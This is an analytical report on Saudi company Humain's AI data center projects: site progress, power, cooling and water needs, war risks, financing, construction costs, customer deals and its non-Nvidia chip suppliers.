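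Humain has 1.1 MW of Nvidia systems running in its cloud, and AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that systems with AMD chips were live in the kingdom. It's not clear which buildings these computers are in, but some may be in rented space. In October 2025, Humain hired Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company, to provide colocation for AI computers, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). In colocation, a customer puts its own computers in somebody else's data center and pays for the space, power and cooling.

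MIS expected to sign that contract on 22 November 2025, about five weeks before Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived. Rented space would explain how Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, could promise to have that shipment running within three days. Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* reported a second hosting contract for Humain in June 2026, worth at least seven times as much as the first.

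Most of the kingdom's 467 MW of data centers belongs to other companies. Center3, part of the largest Saudi telecom company, has built nearly half of the country's data centers, according to *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026).

### The sites under construction

The next center to open will probably be one that MIS is building for Humain. Humain awarded the project on 23 December 2025 and signed the contract on 4 March 2026 (Ismail, 2026, *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN*). Zawya described it as a 12-month contract, so MIS should finish around March 2027.

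In August 2026, Humain enlarged the project from 50 to 250 MW. The original 50 MW was still on schedule that month, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reported that MIS had received a letter of award for the extra 200 MW, which it will build in phases. A letter of award confirms that a contractor has won the work, while a work order authorizes it to start a particular part. On 4 October, Akhbaar24 (2026) reported that MIS had received its first work order, for 50 MW, and expected others later. By then, Humain had therefore ordered work on only a fifth of the 250 MW.

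Humain is also building a center in Riyadh with Center3. MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reported in October that the Egyptian contractor Hassan Allam and India's Sterling & Wilson had won the contract for the first phase. This phase will have 16.2 MW for computers, split between an ordinary 5 MW hall and an 11.2 MW hall for densely packed AI systems. Three more of the larger halls would bring the site to about 50 MW. The contractors have 16 months, so the first phase should be ready in early 2028 if they started promptly. It is less than 2% of the 1 GW that Humain and Center3 want to build up to together.

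The third site is at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of the Neom development in northwestern Saudi Arabia. The Saudi developer DataVolt plans a 1.5 GW campus there, starting with a 360 MW phase. Humain and DataVolt are building the first 100 MW of that phase together. On 31 August 2026, they said construction was under way and the 100 MW would be available in 2028 (Gad, 2026, *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM*).

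By 22 October, the start date had been moved earlier. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the 360 MW facility would open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates could be right if DataVolt opens the first halls in late 2027 and finishes the 100 MW in 2028. But the earlier date came with the announcement of a preliminary customer deal, when Humain had a reason to be optimistic.

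### Al-Saad and the 6 GW campus

Humain's largest project is a 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh. MEED Projects' *Humain*, an entry in a construction database, describes a 24 square kilometer site with six plots of 1 GW each. Humain would develop the first two plots in one phase and the other four in another.

MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported on 24 September that Humain had chosen a contractor for the campus's infrastructure. This normally means work such as roads, drainage and utilities, not the data centers themselves. The contract uses "early contractor involvement", in which the builder helps with the design and pricing before the design is final. This can save time, but it suggests that the design was unfinished.

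Reports differ on how far along the campus is. Middle East AI News reported that construction began in March 2026 and that Humain expected to have 1 GW there no later than 2027. But in May 2026, MEED Projects listed progress as zero and the completion date as November 2029. The later date is much more believable, because Humain didn't choose an infrastructure contractor until September.

The 100 MW center that Humain put out to tender in October, with an option for 200 MW, is also at Al-Saad. It's probably one of the campus's first buildings. Humain had not yet chosen a builder when MEED reported the tender on 16 October.

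| Project | Size | Builder | Stage | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Riyadh center | Up to 100 MW at first | Not stated | Broke ground by August 2025; no opening announced | Second quarter of 2026 |
| First Dammam center | Up to 100 MW at first | Not stated | Broke ground by August 2025; no opening announced | Second quarter of 2026 |
| MIS project (place not stated) | 50 MW, enlarged to 250 MW | MIS | Work order for 50 MW; letter of award for the rest | About March 2027 for 50 MW |
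| Center3 site, Riyadh | 16.2 MW, then 50 MW | Hassan Allam and Sterling & Wilson | First phase contracted in October 2026 | About early 2028 for 16.2 MW |
| Oxagon, Neom | 100 MW of a 360 MW phase; 1.5 GW campus | DataVolt | Under construction | From late 2027 or 2028 |
| Al-Saad center | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | None chosen by mid-October 2026 | Out to tender | Not stated |
| Al-Saad campus | 6 GW | Infrastructure contractor only | Early works or design | November 2029 |

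Humain has also announced a 250 MW center with Together AI, an American cloud company, according to Gad's *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom* (2026). The Saudi government is planning its own data centers, including one in Riyadh called Hexagon. MEED Projects' *SDAIA* lists December 2029 as the completion date for Hexagon's first phase.

### The targets compared with what is running

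Humain's targets have changed less than the headlines suggest:

| When Humain stated it | By 2030 | By 2034 | No date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after its launch in May 2025 | 1.9 GW | 6.6 GW | |
| October 2025 | | | About 6 GW |
| Early September 2026 | 1.9 GW | Over 6 GW | 3 GW |
| November 2026 | 3 GW | | |

The first row comes from Amin's interview with the Financial Times, as summarized by EnterpriseAM, and the second from Saba and Ramadan (2025), who reported the 6 GW plan for Reuters. Both smaller figures were in use in the same week of September 2026. Amin spoke of building "towards 3 gigawatts" in an interview with Martin (2026), published on 7 September in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*. Two days later, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) still gave the target as 1.9 GW by 2030. This is consistent with Humain counting computing capacity in one figure and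 whole buildings in the other, but Amin may have been describing a newer plan.

The 1.9 GW target is more than 1,700 times the 1.1 MW of Nvidia capacity that Humain had running in September. Counting its AMD and other systems would narrow the gap, but probably not by much. To reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would have to open an average of about 475 MW a year for four years. That is slightly more than the total capacity of all the data centers in Saudi Arabia at the start of 2026. A target of 3 GW would require about 750 MW a year.

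Without the 6 GW campus, Humain's announced sites would total about 1.8 GW if all were finished, which isn't enough for either target. That total includes Riyadh, Dammam, all 250 MW of the MIS project, 50 MW with Center3, 200 MW at Al-Saad, the 360 MW phase at Oxagon, the Together AI center and the 500 MW center for xAI. It assumes that none of these overlap, though some may. Humain would therefore need a small part of the 6 GW campus to reach 1.9 GW, and more than a gigawatt of it to reach 3 GW.

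Humain is unlikely to run short of land. In March, Oladimeji reported that the company had secured 211 plots across the kingdom (*Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development*, 2026).

### Getting power to the site

Power plants send electricity over long distances at very high voltage, because less of it turns into heat on the way. A data center needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and more equipment inside to lower it again for the computers. It also needs batteries and usually generators, so that a brief grid fault doesn't interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks.

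For a site as large as 100 MW, the power company first has to check whether its network can carry the load, and may then have to build a new line. The site's owner or the power company also has to buy large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. In recent years buyers worldwide have often waited two years or more for them, partly because so many companies are building data centers.

By August 2025, Humain had secured power for one 100 MW center and was discussing the rest with the energy minister and Saudi power companies, according to Semafor. A year later, Amin told Martin, "I'm not worried about grid capacity." He was trying to attract investors, so he would be unlikely to say otherwise, but he may be right. Humain's chairman is the crown prince, and a state power company is unlikely to make his project wait for electricity.

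Even with enough power plants, the Al-Saad campus would need a power line to the site. Running around the clock at 6 GW, it would use about 53 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of what the kingdom has generated annually in recent years. Its cooling would need the most power on summer afternoons, when air conditioners already strain the grid.

DataVolt intends to run its Oxagon campus entirely on renewable energy, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a legal guide. A solar farm might average about a quarter of its maximum output over day and night, so supplying 100 MW continuously from solar alone would take roughly 400 MW of panels, plus enough batteries to last until morning. Adding wind power would reduce the need for both. DataVolt could also use the grid at night and offset that use with surplus solar power sold during the day. This would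 be cheaper, but the campus would then be entirely renewable only in an accounting sense.

### Cooling in the desert

A 100 MW data center has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. In the densest AI systems, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat away. The operator then has to move that heat into the outside air.

The simplest method is to run the warm liquid through a large radiator while fans blow air across it. This uses hardly any water, but it works only if the air is cooler than the liquid. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks to accept cooling water as warm as 45°C, so operators in most climates can cool them without chillers (large refrigeration machines). But summer afternoons in Riyadh often reach 43°C or more, and air that hot can barely cool water to 45°C, so a site near the city would still need some extra cooling at the hottest times of the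 year.

Chillers can provide that cooling, but they use more electricity. If cooling and other losses add 30% to the power the computers use, a site with a 100 MW connection can run only about 77 MW of computers. The operator has to size the equipment for the hottest afternoon, even if the site needs much less cooling for most of the year.

The alternative is to let water evaporate, as sweat does. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat. 100 MW of heat is 100 million joules every second, so removing all of it this way would take about 42 kilograms of water a second, or 3,600 tonnes a day. A 6 GW campus would need about 216,000 tonnes a day, as much as 720,000 people using 300 liters each. These are upper estimates for hot weather, since an operator can combine the methods and evaporate water only on the hottest days.

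Saudi Arabia gets much of its drinking water by removing the salt from seawater. Modern plants use about 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so making 3,600 tonnes would take less than 1% of the electricity that a 100 MW data center uses in a day. Getting the water inland is harder. Riyadh is nearly 400 km from the Gulf and already depends on long pipelines to supply its residents. Oxagon is on the coast, so getting water there is much easier.

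Neither Humain nor DataVolt seems to have published how much water its sites will use. Gad reported only that Oxagon would have "innovative cooling technologies".

### Fiber and distance

A data center also needs fiber-optic links to its customers, preferably along at least two separate routes so that one cut cable doesn't disconnect it. According to a second Middle East AI News report, Oxagon has access to undersea cables between Europe and Africa. The inland sites depend on cables that run across the kingdom to either coast.

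Many of the cables that connect the region to the rest of the world run through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Gulf. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network company Kentik, said in March 2026 that closing both at once would be "a globally disruptive event" and that he wasn't aware of it ever happening, according to Fortune (2026). Saudi Arabia has coasts on both the Red Sea and the Gulf and could send traffic overland through its neighbors, so it has more options than Bahrain or the UAE. If the international cables failed, a ministry's data center in Riyadh could keep serving Saudi users, but one rented to customers in Europe or Asia would be much less useful.

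### How long it takes to build

MIS has 12 months to build 50 MW, while the contractors on the Center3 site have 16 months to build a third as much. The design, the ground and the equipment already on order can affect construction time more than a building's size does. The 6 GW campus will take longer than either project, with more than three years between August 2026, when MEED Projects expected Humain to award the contract, and the completion date of November 2029.

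On a site that already has power, the longest step is probably construction, which includes electrical and cooling systems that are much more complicated than the walls. On an empty site in the desert, the grid connection could easily take longer. Installing the chips is usually the quickest part. A supplier can deliver racks already assembled and tested, and staff can connect them in weeks or a few months if the power and liquid cooling are ready.

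Amin described a different bottleneck, customers' commitments. He told Martin that Humain could build faster but wanted to match its pace to those commitments, because lenders ask who will use the capacity. By his account, the longest wait may come before construction starts.

### The war and the data centers

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to a second Fortune (2026) report. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

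Amazon divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can use another zone if one fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but an attacker can hit several zones on the same day. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. Amazon had to move work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* described a later strike in Bahrain.

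Saudi Arabia also came under missile and drone attack, but no public report seems to identify a damaged Saudi data center. Some damage may have gone unreported, since operators don't always disclose it. According to Hancock, Humain said in early September that its timeline was still on track despite the war. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of news about its Riyadh and Dammam data centers, which should have opened by then, unless Humain meant its targets for 2030 and 2034.

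Some sites are in more danger than others. Dammam is about 50 km from Bahrain. Riyadh is much farther from Iran, and Oxagon is more than 1,000 km away. Iran has missiles and drones that can fly that far, but distance gives air defenses more time to react. In March, Amin said Humain's strategy relied on "geographic diversity", according to Oladimeji, and its 211 plots would allow that. A single campus with 6 GW on 24 square kilometers would instead concentrate capacity in one place, where damage to a few large substations could shut down much of the site even if the computers were undamaged.

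The war could also delay construction by disrupting shipping. GPUs are valuable and compact enough to fly, but transformers, generators and chillers are heavy and usually travel by sea. Ships bound for Dammam must pass through Hormuz. Humain could instead bring equipment in through the Red Sea ports of Jeddah or Oxagon and truck it inland, but ships from Asia would then have to pass Yemen or go around Africa. MEED reported in September on how the risk in Hormuz was changing investment in Gulf ports. There is no public evidence that a late shipment has delayed any particular Humain site.

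Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so a data center's owner needs separate war cover, and insurers can raise its price at short notice. Lenders may refuse to finance a building without it. There seem to be no public figures for what this cover costs a Saudi data center, or how much the price has risen since March.

Gulf states have nevertheless kept building, as El Chmouri and Sazonov reported in August. Most of Humain's own construction contracts date from after the first strikes. MIS signed its contract three days after those strikes.

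### Delays that chips wouldn't fix

If Nvidia delivered every chip in the October 2026 deal on time, Humain might not have room for them all. The deal's full 84 MW should be in place by August 2027. The only new center with a public completion date before then is the 50 MW first part of the MIS project. The rest would have to go into rented space or the first Riyadh and Dammam centers, if those are ready.

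Humain may also need the MIS building for the 18,000 GB300 chips in its first Nvidia order. In 2025, it planned a 50 MW data center for those chips, according to EnterpriseAM. If the MIS project is that data center, it would have no space left for the 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems that an American customer expects in June 2027. Humain hasn't said which chips will go where.

The next sites won't be ready in time. Oxagon will open in late 2027 at the earliest and the Center3 site in early 2028. Even a builder that started at Al-Saad in January 2027 and matched MIS's planned pace would not finish the 100 MW center until January 2028.

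The shortage of space would be worse under the plan to deploy up to 600,000 chips by late 2028, because they would need roughly 1.4 to 2 GW. The projects smaller than the 6 GW campus add up to just over 1 GW, excluding the Together AI and xAI centers, for which Humain doesn't seem to have given opening dates. That figure includes the optional 100 MW at Al-Saad and 200 MW that MIS had no order to build as of early October. If half the chips go to the United States, the other half might just fit, provided that every contractor finishes by late 2028.

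## Who pays for the data centers and who will use them

In November 2026, Humain arranged about $3.3 billion in funding from Aramco and a Saudi state lender. That would pay to build and equip between 75 and 150 MW of data centers, while Humain wants 3,000 MW by 2030. The rest of the money has to come from its owners, lenders, outside investors or customers. Humain has announced several large customers, but none seems to have signed a binding contract yet.

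### The owners

Aramco closed the purchase of its 49% stake in Humain on 1 November 2026, about a year after signing a non-binding term sheet with PIF. According to the press release that Abdel Azim reproduced, Aramco is contributing about SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain rather than to PIF, so Humain can spend it on data centers.

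Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* described the assets in the preliminary deal as Aramco Digital and a data center with 19,000 Groq chips. Humain gains staff and working computers from them, but no money for construction. If the cash alone had bought the 49%, Humain would be worth about $5.3 billion. The assets presumably make the real figure higher, but Humain is still small for the amount it wants to build.

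The press release gives no cash figure for PIF, which keeps 51%. Most of PIF's $900 billion is in investments it can't quickly turn into cash. PIF (2026) reported a profit of $17 billion on revenue of $120 billion for 2025. It also reported investing more than $199 billion inside Saudi Arabia since 2021, or about $40 billion a year. Humain has to compete with PIF's other projects for this domestic funding.

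In April, PIF (2026) announced a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that puts more weight on financial returns and private investment. Selling half of Humain to Aramco brings in another investor, but the Saudi state also controls Aramco, so the sale adds little private investment.

Humain also plans to raise private money for a data center fund, initially $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to unnamed sources in Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). The fund would help pay for the 250 MW MIS project and might later cover 1 GW. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public, but it had not set a date or size for the sale by September, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

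### The state loans

The lender is the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. On 8 November it signed two loan agreements with Humain worth up to SR2.5 billion ($667 million). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the breakdown:

- up to SR1.1 billion ($293 million) for GPUs, enough for about 25 MW of computers
- up to SR1.4 billion ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW of computers

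The larger loan therefore pays for power that Humain won't need for years. This makes sense if grid connections take longer to arrange than chips do, but Humain risks repaying a loan for a connection that few customers use.

The smaller loan wouldn't cover all the Nvidia chips that Humain wants for its own cloud. The October 2026 deal includes 34 MW for that cloud, 9 MW more than the loan allows for. Neither side has said which chips the loan will buy, or whether they will come from Nvidia.

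Both amounts are maximums, and Infra and Humain haven't disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn. The loans follow a January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion toward 250 MW. Saudi Gulf Projects' *HUMAIN and National Infrastructure Fund Announces $1.2bn Financing to Expand AI Infrastructure* (2026) described the framework's terms as non-binding. Infra has now signed agreements for a little over half of the $1.2 billion. The full amount would come to $4.8 million per megawatt, about half the cost of the buildings alone.

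EnterpriseAM described the framework as a shift from signing memorandums with foreign companies to using domestic money. That has been accurate so far, since all of the $3.3 billion comes from companies or funds that the Saudi state controls.

### What 100 MW costs

MEED estimates that building the 100 MW center at Al-Saad would cost $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Other Saudi prices are similar. Nexithon Technologies put the enlarged MIS contract at more than SR8.77 billion ($2.3 billion) for 250 MW, or about $9.4 million per megawatt. The contract total is close to the $2.5 billion Humain wants for its fund, so the fund might pay for the MIS buildings but not the chips inside them.

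The price of the chips is harder to establish because Nvidia doesn't publish prices and Humain gave none for the October deal. Two Saudi figures from 2026 give a rough range.

The low estimate comes from Infra's loan for GPUs, which works out to $11.7 million per megawatt, or $27,000 to $39,000 per GPU at the power rates in the October deal. Lenders rarely cover the full price of equipment, so the chips probably cost more.

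The high estimate comes from a Saudi government brochure for investors, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (MCIT, 2026). It sets a national goal of 3 GW of AI data centers by 2030 and puts the investment at $130 billion. That is about $43 million per megawatt, which leaves $33 million for chips and other equipment after construction.

The $130 billion calls for some caution because the same number appears in Amazon's announcement of its Humain partnership as the amount AI might add to Saudi GDP by 2030. That may be a coincidence. But the brochure's figure is in line with Jensen Huang's August 2025 estimate to analysts that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion of it going to Nvidia.

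| | 100 MW | 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, at the Al-Saad estimate | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| Chips and other equipment, low estimate | $1.2 billion | $35 billion |
| Chips and other equipment, high estimate | $3.3 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | $2.2–4.3 billion | $65–130 billion |

The high estimate is more believable because it is closer to Huang's. At that estimate, the $3.3 billion from Aramco and Infra wouldn't pay for one fully equipped 100 MW center, and it is about 2.5% of the $130 billion that 3 GW would cost. Spread over the four years to the end of 2030, the total is more than $32 billion a year. To cover that, PIF would have to give Humain about four fifths of what it has been investing in the whole Saudi economy each year.

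Humain may not have to buy all the chips, though. If it rents out space and power, and its customers bring their own computers, its share of the cost of the 3 GW would be closer to the $30 billion for construction. It would then earn much less per megawatt, but its customers would bear the losses on idle chips.

These costs also make it harder to believe that Saudi Arabia can serve AI software for 30% less than the United States. Running 100 MW around the clock takes about 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $44 million at 5 cents each. If the chips last five years and the building 20, together they cost about $280 million to $710 million a year. Even free electricity would reduce the total by only 6 to 13%. MCIT also offers qualifying investors a waiver of Saudi customs duty on GPUs, but American data centers don't pay that duty either.

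### The customers

Humain's largest announced customer is xAI, which agreed in November 2025 to a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia. A year later, neither company seems to have named a site, a builder or an opening date. MCIT's August 2026 brochure quotes Elon Musk as saying that "500 megawatts is just the beginning", but gives no sign of progress. In October, Humain signed a preliminary deal with another customer for a tenth of that capacity. Arab News called it the company's first commercial milestone, which suggests that xAI had not yet committed to its data center.

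Humain announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, more than the cash it is getting from Aramco. The investment gives Musk a reason to keep working with Humain, but it doesn't oblige xAI to rent anything.

AWS is more of a partner than a tenant. Amazon described the 150,000 chips for the AI Zone in Riyadh only as "plans", and its release carried a standard warning that actual results might differ. Under the same partnership, Humain will resell Amazon's cloud services.

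The two companies also plan to jointly invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia, including in training and cloud services. At $43 million per megawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 115 MW, but 150,000 Nvidia chips would need roughly 350 to 500 MW. The 50 MW that the Saudi communications ministry announced for 2028 fits the budget much better.

Amazon is further along with its other Saudi project, a cloud region, which is a group of data centers that offers Amazon's usual services to businesses. Middle East AI News reported that AWS had confirmed a December 2026 launch, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, also described the region as ready to launch this year. Its opening would show that Amazon is serious about the kingdom, but not that the AI Zone is ready.

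Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is the customer in the October deal that Arab News reported. It would take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, in phases starting in the fourth quarter of 2027. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) called the deal a "preliminary framework agreement" and listed Humain and the site's developer, DataVolt, as the other parties. It isn't clear whether Nebius would bring its own GPUs or rent Humain's.

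Humain has released even less about the US customer for 50 MW of Vera Rubin systems. That deal still needed a final agreement when The National reported it. The customer could be one that Humain has already announced, such as xAI or Amazon, in which case the 50 MW wouldn't be additional demand.

Together AI could become one of the largest users, through the 250 MW data center it announced with Humain. At the high estimate, the center would cost nearly $11 billion, more than the $8.3 billion at which investors valued Together AI in July, so the company could hardly guarantee payment for it. Humain is to supply the hardware and capital, and Together AI the software and its network of developers, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Together AI and HUMAIN Partner on 250MW Saudi Data Centre*. Together AI would therefore mostly help Humain find customers.

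Saudi money is on both sides of this deal too. Middle East AI News reported that Aramco Ventures, Aramco's investment arm, led the $800 million funding round that set Together AI's valuation. Investments like this are common in the AI industry and can be sensible, but a lender would give less weight to a customer that depends on one of the borrower's shareholders for money.

Humain's own cloud is the only use of the data centers that has clearly started. Ministries and Aramco could fill much of the 35.1 MW that Humain plans to have by 2027. Neither Humain nor its owners have said whether these customers will pay market prices, so it will be hard to tell how much of the cloud's revenue reflects real demand.

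| Customer | Size | Planned start | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Not public | Agreement announced in November 2025; no binding offtake contract made public |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to 150,000 chips; up to 50 MW by 2028 | By 2028 | Plan |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Not public | Partnership; terms not public |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | From the fourth quarter of 2027 | Preliminary agreement |
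| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | June 2027 | Awaiting a final agreement |
| Humain's own cloud | 35.1 MW | 1.1 MW running; the rest by 2027 | In use; no long-term commitments made public |

Humain has also talked to Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Humain will host Reflection's models, but the companies are only exploring an offtake agreement, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

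### How a customer's promise supports a loan

A strong offtake agreement requires the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. The lender can then look at the customer's finances instead of guessing what computing will cost in five years.

If Humain borrowed $700 million toward a $1 billion building, at 7% interest over 15 years, it would have to repay about $77 million a year. A cautious lender might want the building to earn 1.3 times that, or $100 million, after running costs. If a customer with good credit promises to pay enough to provide that for the full 15 years, Humain can probably get the loan. If the building is only half full, it earns $50 million, and Humain's owners have to cover the other $27 million of the repayment each year.

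Infra appears willing to take more risk than a commercial bank, which would probably want a signed contract or a guarantee from PIF or Aramco. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra requires customers for at least half of a project's capacity, but those customers can still be in "advanced negotiation" when the loan closes. Nebius's 50 MW would be half of the 100 MW that Humain and DataVolt are building together, so even a preliminary agreement with Nebius might be enough.

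Chips are harder to finance than buildings because they lose value quickly. A lender might want its money back in five years. If Humain borrowed 70% of the $3.3 billion for a center's chips and other equipment on those terms, it would owe about $560 million a year, roughly seven times the payment on the building. When a customer brings its own GPUs, Humain avoids most of its borrowing but also gives up most of its possible profit.

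A late export license could disrupt both the loan and the offtake agreement with the customer. Lenders usually release money in stages as the borrower meets conditions, and a lender financing Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia would probably make the license one of those conditions. The offtake agreement normally sets a deadline for delivering the capacity, after which the customer can leave or demand compensation. Humain might negotiate an exception for government delays. This would protect it from paying compensation, but the customer still wouldn't pay for computers that hadn't arrived.

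The cost of a delay depends on what Humain has already bought. In the example above, a six-month wait with an empty building would cost about $38 million in loan payments. If Humain had also borrowed for the chips and they were still in Taiwan, it would owe another $280 million. Getting the license before paying for the chips would be safer, but buyers often have to commit early to secure a place in the queue. A customer could also use the delay to compare offers from the UAE, where approved companies don't need a license.

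### Whether demand will fill the centers

The first few centers will probably find users without much trouble. Humain's small cluster was more than 90% full soon after launch, and both of its owners can send it work. AI companies are looking for power wherever they can get it, and Saudi Arabia may be able to connect a large site faster than many places in Europe or the United States.

Distance matters little for most AI work. MCIT counts more than 3 billion people within 5,000 km of the kingdom and puts the delay at about 30 milliseconds. This must be the one-way time, because a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 km through fiber. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would still barely notice a round trip of 60 milliseconds.

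The government has also tried to ease foreign customers' worries about Saudi law. Under its Global AI Hub Law, a private provider can host a customer's data under the rules of the customer's home country, and foreign governments can run data centers with diplomatic immunity. These protections could matter to a European bank or ministry, but their value depends on whether customers trust the Saudi government to respect them in a dispute.

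MENA Startup Digest reported that Together AI's center aims for more than $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year. This very ambitious target works out to $20 million per megawatt, enough to earn back the center's cost in a little over two years, before running costs. At the power per GPU in Humain's Vera Rubin deal, each GPU would have to bring in about $7.60 an hour, every hour of the year. The target probably includes finished AI services as well as chip rental, and Humain would receive only part of the revenue. But if the project came close to the target, Humain would have little trouble raising money for the next one.

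The case for 3 GW is much weaker. If every outside customer in the table signed, without overlap, they would take about 900 MW, or 30% of the target. More than half of that is xAI's center, which has made no visible progress in a year. Nebius, Together AI and Amazon rent computing to other companies, so their need for Saudi capacity depends on customers they may not have found yet. If demand for AI slowed, they would probably fill their own data centers before paying for Humain's.

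Customers also have reasons to go elsewhere. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the region this year, and every new batch of chips needs approval from the US government. Chinese AI companies might otherwise be natural customers, but a data center needs a license to let them use more than a few hundred of the latest GPUs.

Humain can reduce the risk by building only when customers commit, as Amin says it does. Waiting is less of a drawback for data centers than for many other large projects, because Humain can build them one hall at a time and order newer chips for each. But once Humain has borrowed for a 1 GW grid connection, it has to repay the loan even if customers take only 100 MW.

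## Saudi Arabia's other chip suppliers

Humain has arranged to use AI chips from four other American companies: AMD, Qualcomm, Groq and Amazon. AMD is the furthest along. Its chips were running in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026, and by the end of the year they could provide more of Humain's computing power than Nvidia's do.

### AMD and Cisco

Humain's first deal with AMD, in May 2025, was worth $10 billion for 500 MW, according to Kahn. That is $20 million per megawatt, slightly below the low estimate of $22 million for a fully equipped data center. Either AMD's chips are cheap or the $10 billion doesn't cover everything.

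In November 2025 AMD and Humain announced a joint venture with Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, to build up to 1 GW of AI infrastructure by 2030. According to AMD (2025), all three planned to invest in the venture and be its "exclusive technology partners", which presumably keeps Nvidia's chips out of its data centers. The first phase was to be 100 MW in 2026, and Fierce Network's *AMD, Cisco, HUMAIN team to deploy 1GW of AI infrastructure* reported that AMD would supply its MI450 chips.

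The American Bazaar linked the first 100 MW to Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generating models. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma, so Luma is another customer that depends partly on Saudi money.

The system that went live in August 2026 differed from the original plan. It uses the MI355X, an older chip than the MI450, and AMD did not give the system's size. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest cluster outside the United States for inference, which means running trained models. Middle East AI News also quoted Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, as saying that 13,000 AMD GPUs would be deployed in 2026. An MI355X draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 13,000 would need about 18 MW for the GPUs alone, or about 30 MW in total if the systems use as much power per GPU as Humain's B300 systems. Even if all 13,000 are running by the end of December, they would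 account for less than a third of the 100 MW planned for this year.

The next phase is up to 250 MW of MI400 chips, the series that includes the MI450. AMD expects the first of this capacity to come online in the second half of 2027. That is about a year late, although the batch is now much larger. AMD still says the venture is on track for 1 GW by 2030, which would mean adding roughly 720 MW more in about three years.

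Humain is responsible for the buildings, and it hasn't named a site for the 250 MW. It is already short of space for the Nvidia systems due in mid-2027, so the two suppliers may compete for the same halls.

### Qualcomm, Groq and Amazon

Qualcomm makes most of its money from phone chips and is new to AI data centers. Covington, the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the Humain deal, described Humain as "targeting" 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 racks starting in 2026, which is a goal rather than an order. Qualcomm lists an AI200 rack at 160 kilowatts, so 200 MW would be about 1,250 racks.

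The only Qualcomm delivery with a public chip count is of an older product, the AI 100. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* reported that Humain had received racks of them. The most powerful AI 100 card draws about 150 watts, so 1,024 of them would use about 0.15 MW, less than a thousandth of the target.

In August 2026 the software company Adobe agreed to move its regional "AI data captioning" work onto Humain's Qualcomm systems, according to Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads* (2026). Qualcomm gave the brand name, Dragonfly, but not the power or the chip model, so it is unclear whether any AI200 racks have arrived.

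Humain may have more influence over Qualcomm than over Nvidia. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Humain was its first data center customer. In November Qualcomm kept its data center target of $5 billion for fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). At the $11.7 million per megawatt that Infra's loan allows for GPUs, 200 MW of chips would cost $2.3 billion, nearly half that target. Qualcomm may charge less, but losing Humain's order would still noticeably reduce its data center sales.

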